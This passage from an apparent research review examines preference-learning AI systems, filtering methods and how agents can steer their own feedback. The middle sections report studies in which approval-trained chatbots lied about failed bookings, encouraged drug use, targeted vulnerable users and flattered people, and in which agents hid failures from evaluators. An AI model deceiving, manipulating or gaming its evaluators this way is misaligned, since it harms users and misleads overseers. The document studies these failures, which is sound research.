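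But some influence increases reward immediately. In the movable-target example, the assistant plans only one step ahead and still puts most of its effort into influencing the user. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes readers trust the system less later, so a short-sighted recommender has more incentive to use it than a far-sighted one. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

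A system can also be less short-sighted than it looks. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted viewing time of the whole session, and engineers regularly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle is a standard way of improving a long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, it produces the same behaviour as explicit long-term planning.

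A stricter remedy is to forbid the agent from influencing the user's preferences, which means setting v = 0 in the movable-target example. This works there because u and v are separate controls. In practice the same action often both helps the user and influences her preferences, since a draft that saves her time also shows her what quick drafts are like. The designer also needs to know how the user's preferences would have developed without the agent, and for a social media feed it's hard to say what "without the agent" would mean. And people use tutors and therapists to change, so a ban would rule out the main benefit of an AI tutor or therapist.

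Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the agent's influence rather than banning it. Their agent maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit covers conflict between layers of preference, from short-term wants to lasting values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that she wouldn't look back at the end and wish things had gone differently. But she would judge this by the preferences she has at the end, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want preference change to be "bounded against manipulation", and that limit would have to protect him. Their proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much of each kind of change to allow.

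Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences removes the assistant's reason to move her target in the movable-target example, but it can also give an agent a reason to prevent harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whichever job they do. If a player starts out caring only about serving finished dishes, a robot that scores the game by this initial preference has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, because she might find that she likes it. Relearning her preferences every so often wouldn't necessarily help, because if the agent has kept her views from changing, she will report the same ones again. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for treating the preferences they infer today as the goal.

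*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow legitimate changes of mind, such as those that come from careful thought, but might ignore others. To tell them apart, the AI would have to know why someone's answers changed, and a record of the answers alone doesn't contain that.

Another approach is to ask people later. *RLHS* (2025) trains a chatbot on ratings that take into account how its advice would turn out, instead of on people's immediate reactions. In a human study, participants rated a chatbot before and after learning the outcome. The version trained on hindsight scored significantly higher on the later rating than the version trained on immediate reactions, and its ratings no longer dropped once people knew the outcome. Asking later corrects for information people lacked at first, but it can't correct for a change in their standards, because it moves the evaluation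 closer to the final-reward objective.

### Models that learn to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what language models do when user approval is the reward. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with prior safety training, to get positive feedback from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in therapy-style conversations and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting is unrealistic, but it is the closest of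 their tests to the conspiracy example, because the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what the user did.

In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy users would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference to the therapy results, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change.

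In that experiment the chatbot could tell which users to target. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They used a system for training empathetic chatbots, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional reaction, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute and readers vote on the answer.

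Before training, the chatbot told about 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, while training with no validation-seekers left it unchanged. The chatbot still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking to be told if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. In the groups with the most validation-seekers, the figure rose by about 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

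Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots that could see each user's goal. These chatbots sided with validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. In the terms used earlier, the chatbot that couldn't observe θ served its users' average preferences, and the one that could observe θ served each user's own preferences. Perfect information about what users wanted changed who was flattered, because some users wanted flattery, but neither chatbot was better than the original model at siding only with people who were in the right.

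The effect isn't limited to chatbots that Zhang and colleagues trained. They could compare six publicly released empathetic models with their base models, and five of the six were also more likely than their base models to side with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. In the largest case, the rate rose from 30 to 64 per cent. But these models differ from their base models in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted the effect for two models, only one of which clearly showed it.

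Simulated users make these experiments possible, but they don't behave quite like people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a more sycophantic turn from either a person or a chatbot predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other. With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss a spiral of sycophancy that would occur with real people. It could also exaggerate the danger. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, points out that real users have outside knowledge and can penalise a model for making things up.

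In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), models explicitly instructed to manipulate made participants more likely to reverse a belief in all three sets of results. The effect on what participants did with their money was weaker, and clear in only one set. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment measures how far people can be influenced, but it doesn't test whether training on approval would lead a model to manipulate people.

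Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the problem in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Training a model directly on those ratings would reward it for producing more such conversations. It is not clear from the data whether this has happened, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

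They also found a few cases in which the harm seemed to have occurred. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages written by the chatbot, and many regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Another group had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most users in this second group expressed no regret and went on believing the theories. If a designer had asked both groups for a rating in hindsight, the first would have reported the harm, while most of the second would probably have approved.

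## Can a filter remove the agent's own influence from its signal?

People who favour filtering have a natural reply to the worry that an agent will steer its own feedback: include the agent's influence in the model and let the filter correct for it. To see when this works, suppose again that the user's θ is fixed, and that compliments in the quick drafts raise her ratings of them:

dY = (θ + cu) dt + σ dW

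Here u is the amount of complimenting and c is how strongly it raises the ratings. In the examples below, θ = 1, c = 0.5 and σ = 1, and the assistant starts with m = 0 and P = 1.

### When the agent knows its influence

If the assistant knows c, it includes the compliments in the change it expects to see:

dm = (P/σ²)(dY − (m + cu) dt)

The filter is then exact, and the variance follows the same schedule whatever u is, so the separation theorem applies again.

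A small mistake about c does limited harm. If the designer sets c to 0.45 and u stays at 1, the estimate settles 0.05 too high. The filter's reported standard deviation falls below that error only after about 400 units of time.

The assistant must also know u, which may be hard. The same phrase can please one reader and annoy another, and if training made the drafts flattering, there may be no record of how flattering each one was.

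### When the filter leaves the influence out

Now suppose the filter assumes c = 0 while the assistant keeps u at 1. The ratings drift at 1.5, so after time t the estimate averages 1.5t/(1 + t). The filter reports a variance of 1/(1 + t).

| Time | Average estimate of θ (truth: 1) | Reported standard deviation | Error in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
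| 99 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 999 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 16 |

The estimate is right on average at t = 2, but only because the prior lowers it by as much as the compliments raise it. After that, the estimate gets less accurate as more data arrive, while the assistant becomes more certain of it.

Checking the innovations won't reveal the problem while u stays at 1, because the ratings look exactly like those of a user with θ = 1.5 who ignores compliments. If the assistant stopped complimenting her at t = 99, her ratings would fall short of the forecast by an average total of about 13 over the next 30 units of time, while the standard deviation of that total under the model is only 5.5. But the filter would take 100 units of time after the compliments stopped to halve its error.

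The error is larger if the assistant's behaviour depends on its estimate. Suppose it compliments her more as its estimate of how much she likes quick drafts rises, with u = m. The compliments raise the ratings, which raise the estimate, which leads to more compliments. The average estimate then reaches 1.8 at t = 99 and eventually settles at θ/(1 − c) = 2. If c were 1, the average estimate would reach 4.6 at t = 99 and grow without limit. The reported standard deviation at t = 99 is 0.1 in every case.

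### Estimating the influence as well

A more careful designer treats c as a second hidden quantity. The Kalman-Bucy filter can handle this because the signal is still linear in θ and c once the assistant has chosen u. Suppose c has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and is independent of θ.

With u = 1 throughout, the ratings measure only the sum θ + c. The variance of θ is

(1 + t)/(1 + 2t)

which falls from 1 towards 0.5 and stays there for ever. The assistant learns that the sum is 1.5 and, having no evidence about how to divide it, attributes 0.75 to each. Its estimate of θ is still wrong, but it now reports a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.1, and the truth is well within that range.

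The remaining uncertainty depends entirely on the priors. If P₀ and C are the prior variances of θ and c, the variance of θ levels off at

u²CP₀ / (P₀ + u²C)

A designer could lower this limit by studying other people. In a trial that added compliments to drafts at random, the average difference in ratings would estimate the typical c, and the spread between users would give C. If that spread had a standard deviation of 0.2, C would be 0.04, and the standard deviation of θ could fall only to about 0.2.

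The assistant can do better by sometimes leaving the compliments out. After t₁ units of time with compliments (u = 1) and t₀ without (u = 0), the variance of θ is

1 / (1 + t₀ + t₁/(1 + t₁))

The last term in the denominator never reaches 1, so 99 units of complimented ratings give slightly less information about θ than one unit of plain ones. Ten plain units would bring the standard deviation of θ down to 0.29, and 98 would bring it to 0.1. This brings back the dual effect. The assistant can still plan using its joint belief about θ and c, but sending a plain draft is now also a way to learn about θ.

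In principle, u never has to be zero as long as it varies. For an agent that starts with no idea of c, the share of its data that effectively counts towards θ is

(variance of u) / (mean of u²)

This share is one half if the agent divides its time equally between u = 0 and u = 1, but only one tenth if it divides its time equally between u = 1 and u = 2, because it then has to extrapolate to u = 0. Extrapolation also assumes that the effect is linear. If a few compliments raise the ratings by 0.5 and further ones add nothing, the average rating is 1.5 at both u = 1 and u = 2. The assistant would conclude that compliments have no effect and that θ is 1.5.

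### When plain periods are missing or misleading

Some of the agent's influences can't be reduced to zero. Every draft has some tone, and a chatbot can't collect ratings of a conversation it took no part in. The designer therefore has to choose which tone counts as neutral, and the ratings don't determine that choice.

Plain periods can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the assistant leaves out compliments only on urgent jobs, when the user cares more about speed and her θ is 1.6. It sees an average of 1.6 without compliments and 1.5 with them, and infers that compliments slightly annoy her. Choosing the plain drafts at random would fix this.

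Randomising over single drafts wouldn't help if her ratings depend on the difference between the current level of compliments and the level she is used to. After a long period at u = 1, the compliments would no longer affect her ratings, which would average 1, the true θ. When the assistant stopped complimenting her, the plain drafts would seem cold and the average would drop to 0.5. The assistant would infer that θ is 0.5, although the earlier ratings were the accurate ones. To get accurate ratings again, it would have to wait for her to get used to plain drafts, and by then her preferences might have changed too.

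*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay by Kosoy, shows the general limit by studying agents that never directly perceive their reward. In its first example, an agent has two hypotheses about which states are valuable. Under one, the first action is best in every round, and under the other, the second action is. The agent observes the same thing whatever it does, so it can never learn which action to take, even though nothing in this world is irreversible. If it starts out considering the hypotheses equally likely, both actions will always have the same expected reward.

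Kosoy concludes that the reward should depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. The essay proves that for any reward satisfying a precise version of this condition, some experiment is sure to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. For the drafting assistant, a period without compliments is such an experiment if her reaction to the plain drafts reveals the θ she had beforehand.

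An experiment may still spoil what it measures. In another of the essay's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent can learn from an occasional look but must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

### When the agent controls what a person sees

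An agent can change a person's ratings by complimenting her or by controlling what she sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the second in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's comparisons. In their model, evaluators compare runs of an agent's behaviour but see only part of each run and judge the rest from their beliefs, while the learning algorithm assumes that they saw everything.

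In one example, an agent installs a driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a second program, CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress the installation's error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. Suppose hiding a failure reduces the true value by a further 5, and an evaluator who sees nothing in the log about CUDA thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 per cent chance that the agent never tried.

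| What happens after the driver is installed | True total | Total as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | −9 | −1 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −1 |

Hiding a failure makes the outcome look 3 units better but leaves it 5 units worse. An agent trained on these evaluations learns to hide failures whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. Here that threshold is one half. Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this task, and their behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

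Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose CUDA rarely installs successfully, so the agent should stop after the driver, but the evaluator now puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60 per cent. Stopping then looks worth −5, worse than an open failure, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to avoid a silent log.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better to the evaluators than a reference policy does and makes them overestimate its results by more on average. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent makes evaluators underestimate its results by less than they would under the reference policy, but achieves less by doing so. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the learned reward but not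 truly best must show at least one of these behaviours relative to any truly best policy that scores lower on the learned reward.

The obvious correction is to model what the evaluator can see, much as the assistant would subtract a known cu. This removes the mistaken assumption, but the feedback may still not determine the reward. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's feedback therefore depends only on the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she considers them equally likely, values of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for ordinary success fit the feedback as well as the true values, which are both 11. An agent that inferred 21 and 1 would have a strong reason to suppress errors. As with θ + c, more feedback of the same kind can't rule out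 the wrong values.

In other cases the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. The ordinary method failed in all four, while the method that modelled the evaluator's view found the best policy in three. They attribute one success to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also prove that without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But when ambiguity remains, some rewards that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than making no correction.

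One remedy they mention is to combine evaluations based on partial views, which take few resources, with some that take more but let people see everything. These full evaluations serve the same purpose as the assistant's plain drafts. The model also leaves out the risk that an agent will simply tell people its work went well.

### How errors in the model spread

The agent may have an incomplete view too. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that never sees the true state of an interaction, such as what a user currently believes or is trying to do. The learner infers that state with a filter, using an imperfect model estimated from data, and uses the inferred state to interpret people's comparisons.

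Each step of the filter adds some error. Zolnouri and Cayci define a number α that depends on how quickly the influence of past hidden states fades and how much the observations from different states overlap. If α is below 1, the expected error in the belief is at most the single-step error bound divided by 1 − α, however long the interaction lasts. With α = 0.5, the limit is twice the single-step bound. The condition fails for a hidden quantity that never changes, such as a constant θ or c, because nothing makes the filter's early errors fade.

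Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three terms. The first comes from sampling and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other two, one for the faulty model and one for the adjustment that keeps the estimate stable, don't shrink with more comparisons. With the settings they choose, both grow roughly as the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires beliefs about four times as accurate. The true error could be smaller than the bound, but the compliments example shows that a lasting error of this kind can occur.

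Zolnouri and Cayci compare the accurate and the faulty filter on the same recorded history. They leave out the possibility that a faulty filter would lead the agent to act differently and so collect different data. In the compliments example, that feedback raised the average estimate at t = 99 from 1.49 to 1.8.

### Filters that allow for a wrong model

Robust filters allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Allan and Cohen (2017), in *Parameter Uncertainty in the Kalman–Bucy Filter*, in effect run the filter under every possible setting of the uncertain parameters. They subtract a penalty from each estimate according to how implausible its parameters are, and take the largest result as an upper estimate. For a lower estimate, they add the penalty instead and take the smallest result. The two estimates form a range of plausible values. They get a point estimate by minimising the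 worst-case expected loss, with the same penalties subtracted.

The penalties address the common criticism that worst-case methods prepare for very implausible models and perform poorly under likely ones. The penalty can be updated alongside the filter, and the same calculation works for any function of the hidden quantity. But it requires solving a partial differential equation, which takes much more computing than the ordinary filter.

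This first version covers mistakes about how the hidden quantity moves, such as misjudging how quickly a user's preferences change, but it takes the sensor as known. *Pathwise Stochastic Control with Applications to Robust Filtering* (Allan and Cohen, 2019) extends the method to uncertainty about how strongly the signal responds to the hidden quantity. It also includes the likelihood in the penalty, so that parameters that fit the data badly count as less plausible. The penalty must also cover rapid changes in the parameters, since parameters that could vary as fast as the noise would fit almost anything. With a constant u, however, the likelihood can't help separate θ from c, because every way of dividing 1.5 between them fits equally well.

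The model closest to the compliments problem is in *A filtering problem with uncertainty in observation*, where Ji, Kong and Sun (2019) add an unknown drift to the signal. The drift may vary, but its size never exceeds a known bound. They look for the estimate with the smallest worst-case mean squared error. They prove that a worst-case drift exists and that the best estimate is the ordinary filter's estimate for a signal with that drift. A companion paper, *A robust Kalman-Bucy filtering problem* (Ji, Kong and Sun, 2019), places the unknown drift in the hidden quantity instead.

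Suppose, for simplicity, that the bias is constant, unrelated to θ and no larger than 0.5 in either direction, and that the assistant estimates θ by multiplying the average rating by a fixed number. At t = 99, the multiplier with the smallest worst-case error is 0.79, whereas the ordinary filter uses 0.99. If the average rating is 1.5, the robust estimate is 1.19, which is closer than the ordinary estimate to the true value of 1. But if the bias were −0.5, the average rating would be 0.5, and the robust estimate of 0.40 would be further from the truth than the ordinary one.

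The estimate improves little, with the typical worst-case error falling only from 0.50 to 0.45. The greater benefit is showing that the error could be 0.45, whereas the ordinary filter estimates it at 0.1. More ratings would hardly reduce the 0.45 figure.

Knowing how large the bias could be can be enough to prevent a bad decision. In the earlier example, the user's true θ was −0.5, and compliments raised the average rating to 0.3. Suppose the assistant knows only that its compliments add between 0 and 0.8. After enough ratings, it can infer that θ is between −0.5 and 0.3. It still can't tell whether she prefers quick drafts, so it has a reason to ask her.

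The assistant could also cut its compliments by three quarters. If their effect shrinks in proportion, they can now add at most 0.2, and the average rating falls to −0.3. θ is then between −0.5 and −0.3, so the assistant can conclude that she prefers careful drafts without learning c or sending a draft without compliments.

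## How filters perform on preference and reward data

In the worked examples so far, the noise has been Gaussian and the signal has depended on θ in a known way. AI systems usually learn from coarser data, such as which of two answers a person picks or whether a program passes a test. Researchers have run Kalman filters and related filters on such data, mostly with simulated people.

### Learning a reward function from choices

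Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a Kalman filter to learn what an annotator values from her choices between pairs of short clips of a robot moving. The hidden quantity is the set of weights in a neural network that scores each clip. To link the scores to her answers, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice:

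probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the scores of the two clips. This is an S-shaped curve, so the ordinary Kalman filter doesn't apply. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate. If p is the predicted probability of choosing A, the curve has slope p(1 − p) there. It is steepest for an even choice and almost flat when one clip looks much better. After each answer, the filter makes the usual correction, a gain times an innovation.

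The filter also needs a variance for the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), but Zhou and Biyik fix it at 0.07, partly to allow for mistaken labels. To see what difference this makes with one parameter, let θ be how much higher the drafting assistant's user scores a quick draft than a careful one, and let P = 1.

| Estimate before | Draft she chooses | Exact Bayesian estimate | Tangent with variance p(1 − p) | Tangent with variance 0.07 |
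|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quick | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Careful | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The tangent does little harm in either case. The fixed variance makes the filter update too much on an answer that could easily have gone either way, and barely update on one that contradicts a confident estimate. An agent that is confidently wrong would therefore be slow to accept correction. These figures don't apply directly to Zhou and Biyik's networks, which have many more parameters and a different scale, but Zhou and Biyik found their method sensitive to every noise setting. When the updates were too strong, the predictions improved over the first few answers and then got steadily worse, and when they were too weak, the network barely learned.

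A full Kalman filter would also need too much memory. The 4,096 connections between the network's two 64-unit layers would alone require a covariance matrix with nearly 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik first train the network on eight labelled pairs and record how its weights move. They then let the filter adjust the weights only along the 200 main directions of that movement, which reduces the covariance matrix to 40,000 entries. Randomly chosen directions need no initial data and work about as well if there are enough of them.

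To choose each question, the method draws 100 networks from the current belief and looks for a pair of clips on which their predictions differ. If half the networks give clip A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred and half give it 10 per cent, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. If they all give it 50 per cent, the answer provides no information, because it would be equally random whichever network was right.

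Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other Bayesian methods on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. For each method, a program answered up to 60 questions using the task's true reward, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. They scored each method on how well it predicted other choices over the whole run.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | PreferenceEKF's lead in score |
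|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Trains five networks separately | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | Fits a Gaussian around the best-fitting network | 0.21 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of one network | 0.25 |
| Last-layer sampling | Samples many settings of the final layer | 0.01, not significant |

PreferenceEKF performed as well as last-layer sampling and took about 12 minutes, while last-layer sampling took 780. The difference is partly due to the set-up, in which the filter updates on only the newest answer while the other methods also revisit all the earlier ones. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' computation to match the filter's, the filter was still the fastest, and last-layer sampling was the only other method that learned well.

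Choosing questions carefully raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01 over random questions, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.077), although the same selection rule raised the ensemble's score by 0.12. Some methods predicted choices better than others, but robots performed about equally well whichever method's rewards they were trained on.

Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from human crowd workers. No method predicted these choices well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't help any of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things. A Gaussian belief has a single peak, so it can't represent a crowd in which half the people value speed and half value care. They designed their method for a single annotator and suggest using particle filters for mixed groups, since these allow several peaks. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it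 with a single human annotator.

### Smoothing a training signal

Several papers that combine Kalman filters with rewards address a different problem. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) models a program's average total reward per attempt at a task as a hidden random walk, and treats the total from each attempt as a noisy observation of that average. It subtracts the estimated average from the observed total and divides by √P, the filter's uncertainty. The training algorithm learns from the result.

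This method smooths a training signal and does not infer a person's objective. In CartPole, one of the two test tasks, the program earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, so the goal is not in doubt.

The usual method, Z-scoring, uses a running mean and standard deviation instead of a filter. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, filtering cut the number of attempts needed to reach a target score from 306 to 77 in CartPole and from 991 to 750 in a simulated moon landing. Xia and Li report these figures without error bars. When they varied the filter's setting for how fast the average moves, CartPole took between 69 and 75 attempts at the three slowest settings, 170 at the next and 98 at the fastest. This uneven pattern suggests chance has a large effect.

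*Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The model writes 12 answers to each problem, and a fixed rule gives each answer a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. The standard method, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, while the paper's method compares it with a Kalman estimate. On the hard problems in one dataset, a small Llama model's accuracy was 34.0 per cent with GRPO and 51.9 per cent with the Kalman method. In another dataset, the figures were 18.6 and 20.9 per cent.

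With their noise settings, a filter that starts out unsure gives all 12 rewards nearly equal weight, so its estimate is close to the plain average. The improvement may therefore come mostly from dividing by √P, which is much smaller than the spread of the rewards and so magnifies the signal. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) filters the difficulty of training problems, and *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (2026) filters the ratios that correct for slightly outdated training data, but none of these quantities describes what a person wants.

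### Hidden types and particle filters

If people fall into a few distinct types, a list of probabilities, one for each type, suits the problem better than a Gaussian. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) studies a system that repeatedly picks an item for a user whose type is hidden and sees a noisy rating. This resembles Wonham's setting with the switching rates set to zero, except that a type fixes only how the user ranks the items, so two users of the same type can use the rating scale differently.

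Suppose a user has rated three quick drafts and three careful ones, averaging 6 for the quick drafts and 8 for the careful ones, with a noise variance of 1. If she prefers quick drafts, her true average for careful drafts can't be higher than for quick ones, so the best fit is 7 for both. The ratings are then about 20 times less likely than if she prefers careful drafts, which raises the probability that she prefers careful drafts from 50 to 95 per cent. A harsher user with averages of 2 and 4 would provide the same evidence. These probabilities are approximate because the method uses the best fit for each type of user instead of averaging over all the ratings that type might give.

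The system then picks items by Thompson sampling over the types. Mwai and colleagues simulated five types of user and ten items over 200 rounds. When users of the same type shared a rating scale, the system did about as well as a method given each type's exact average ratings, though that method settled on good choices sooner. When their scales differed, the system did better, because the averages were wrong for many users. Both did far better than Thompson sampling without types. The results were similar for 100 simulated users with preferences fitted to real film ratings, including when the system had to learn the types' rankings from data.

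A particle filter can represent beliefs of almost any shape. It keeps a set of guesses, called particles, and weights each by how well it predicts the latest observation. It then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies this method to θ. Each particle is a guess about what a person wants a robot to do, and the observations are the person's actions. The filter also predicts how goals change. For example, "put food in the oven" may become a possible goal once the oven is open. The robot's estimate is the particle with the highest weight, which avoids a meaningless average of two goals but doesn't account for how close the second-highest weight is.

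*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI-26) uses particles to track a different hidden quantity in an assistance game, the robot's belief. A person who wants to teach the robot has to know what it currently believes but sees only its actions, so the method represents her guesses about that belief with 100 particles. The robot itself learns θ from her actions with an ordinary Bayesian update, which assumes that she favours better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

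They tested the method on a cooking task and a grid world, ten times each, against three alternatives:

- a method by Malik and colleagues that assumes a perfectly rational person
- a variant of it that allows for mistakes but ignores her view of the robot's belief
- a method that learns to coordinate without an explicit model of her

In the cooking task, the robot using the particle method assigned the highest probability to the simulated person's true goal, and it earned the highest reward in the two larger kitchens, which had eight and ten recipes. These are small problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier tests of assistance games, with around ten or fewer possible goals, as small-scale. The comparison is also not quite fair. The simulated person plans with the robot's joint value function if the algorithm has one and otherwise ignores the robot's actions, so each robot may have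 worked with a different sort of partner.

Li and colleagues also varied how rational the person was. Her estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260 steps at their default setting, and after 80 steps when she almost always chose the best action. Her estimate never became accurate when she acted nearly at random. But the robot ended up less sure of her true goal when she was most rational than when she was slightly less rational. Knowing what the robot believes is therefore not enough for good teaching, because her actions also have to distinguish her goal from the alternatives.

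### Preferences that drift

When θ follows a random walk, a Kalman-Bucy filter gives old data less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) does the same when training language models on dated comparisons. The hidden quantity is the current reward function, and the observations are Bradley-Terry choices from different dates. The paper's method, NS-DPO, multiplies a comparison's weight by a constant γ for each further step into the past. In the earlier example with σ = 2 and η = 0.1, the filter's gain settles at 0.05, so a rating's weight falls by about 5 per cent per unit of time, much as it would with γ = 0.95. The filter also gives the uncertainty of its estimate, whereas NS-DPO produces only a trained model.

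To simulate drift, Son and colleagues labelled the comparisons with one reward model and then switched to another, either suddenly or gradually. NS-DPO did significantly better than methods that ignored dates, and when there was no drift it did as well as standard training. Son and colleagues relate their approach to two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, privileged reward and initial reward. NS-DPO treats the latest recorded preferences as the right ones, and users then get a model that no longer changes.

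More recent systems adapt while in use. *PREFER* (2026) summarises reviews for a simulated user and learns which aspects of a product she cares about. When her preferences were stable, a version that learned from feedback scored 0.40 over the last 20 rounds, and a version that didn't scored 0.10. When her interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the estimates followed with a delay. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't. This may be because a system that keeps showing the same aspect gets little feedback about the others, a problem that resembles the turn-off phenomenon in cautious controllers.

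In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model initially performed as well as the model it was compared against. It won more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95 per cent after 200. It also retained earlier preferences when the experimenters added new ones, but the new preferences were compatible with the old ones, which made them easier to handle than a change of mind.

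Without such training, language models often fail to detect that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (April 2026) gave 25 models long histories of conversations with a user and tested whether they could infer her current preference. They mostly failed, even when given every relevant conversation. Mentioning the new preference more often than the old one didn't reliably help. In histories written by one model, average accuracy was 21.5 per cent when the new preference came up more often and 29.2 per cent when the old one did. Newer models may do better.

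Real people's preferences drift too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers trained models on participants' answers to moral questions and tested them on later answers. For participants with unstable preferences, the models' errors increased over time in three of four settings.

### What the learner could change

In these experiments, the learner's choices had different effects on the data and on the hidden quantity:

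| Study | Source of the feedback | What the learner's choices could change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Mostly a program, with one test on crowd workers' labels | Which clips the annotator compares |
| Xia and Li | A fixed scoring rule | The average reward itself |
| Mwai and colleagues | Simulated users | Which item the user rates |
| Li and colleagues | A simulated person | How she teaches, but not what she wants |
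| Son and colleagues | Recorded comparisons with simulated drift | Nothing |
| *PREFER* | A simulated user | What she sees and reacts to |
| *Moral Change or Noise?* | Real participants | Nothing |

The learner changes the hidden quantity only in Xia and Li's experiments and in similar work on training signals, where that change is the purpose of training and no person is involved. In the tests with people or simulated users, preferences stay fixed, change on a schedule the experimenters set, or change for the participants' own reasons. A good result is therefore evidence that a method can estimate θ, but not evidence of what will happen when the agent can gain by moving θ.

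*Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (2011) used a Kalman filter to track changes in users' tastes for a recommender system, and proposed as future work adding a control signal for the recommendations. If that signal included the effect of recommendations on taste, the filter could track users' tastes more accurately. But a controller that maximised predicted satisfaction could use the same model to choose recommendations that make users easier to please.
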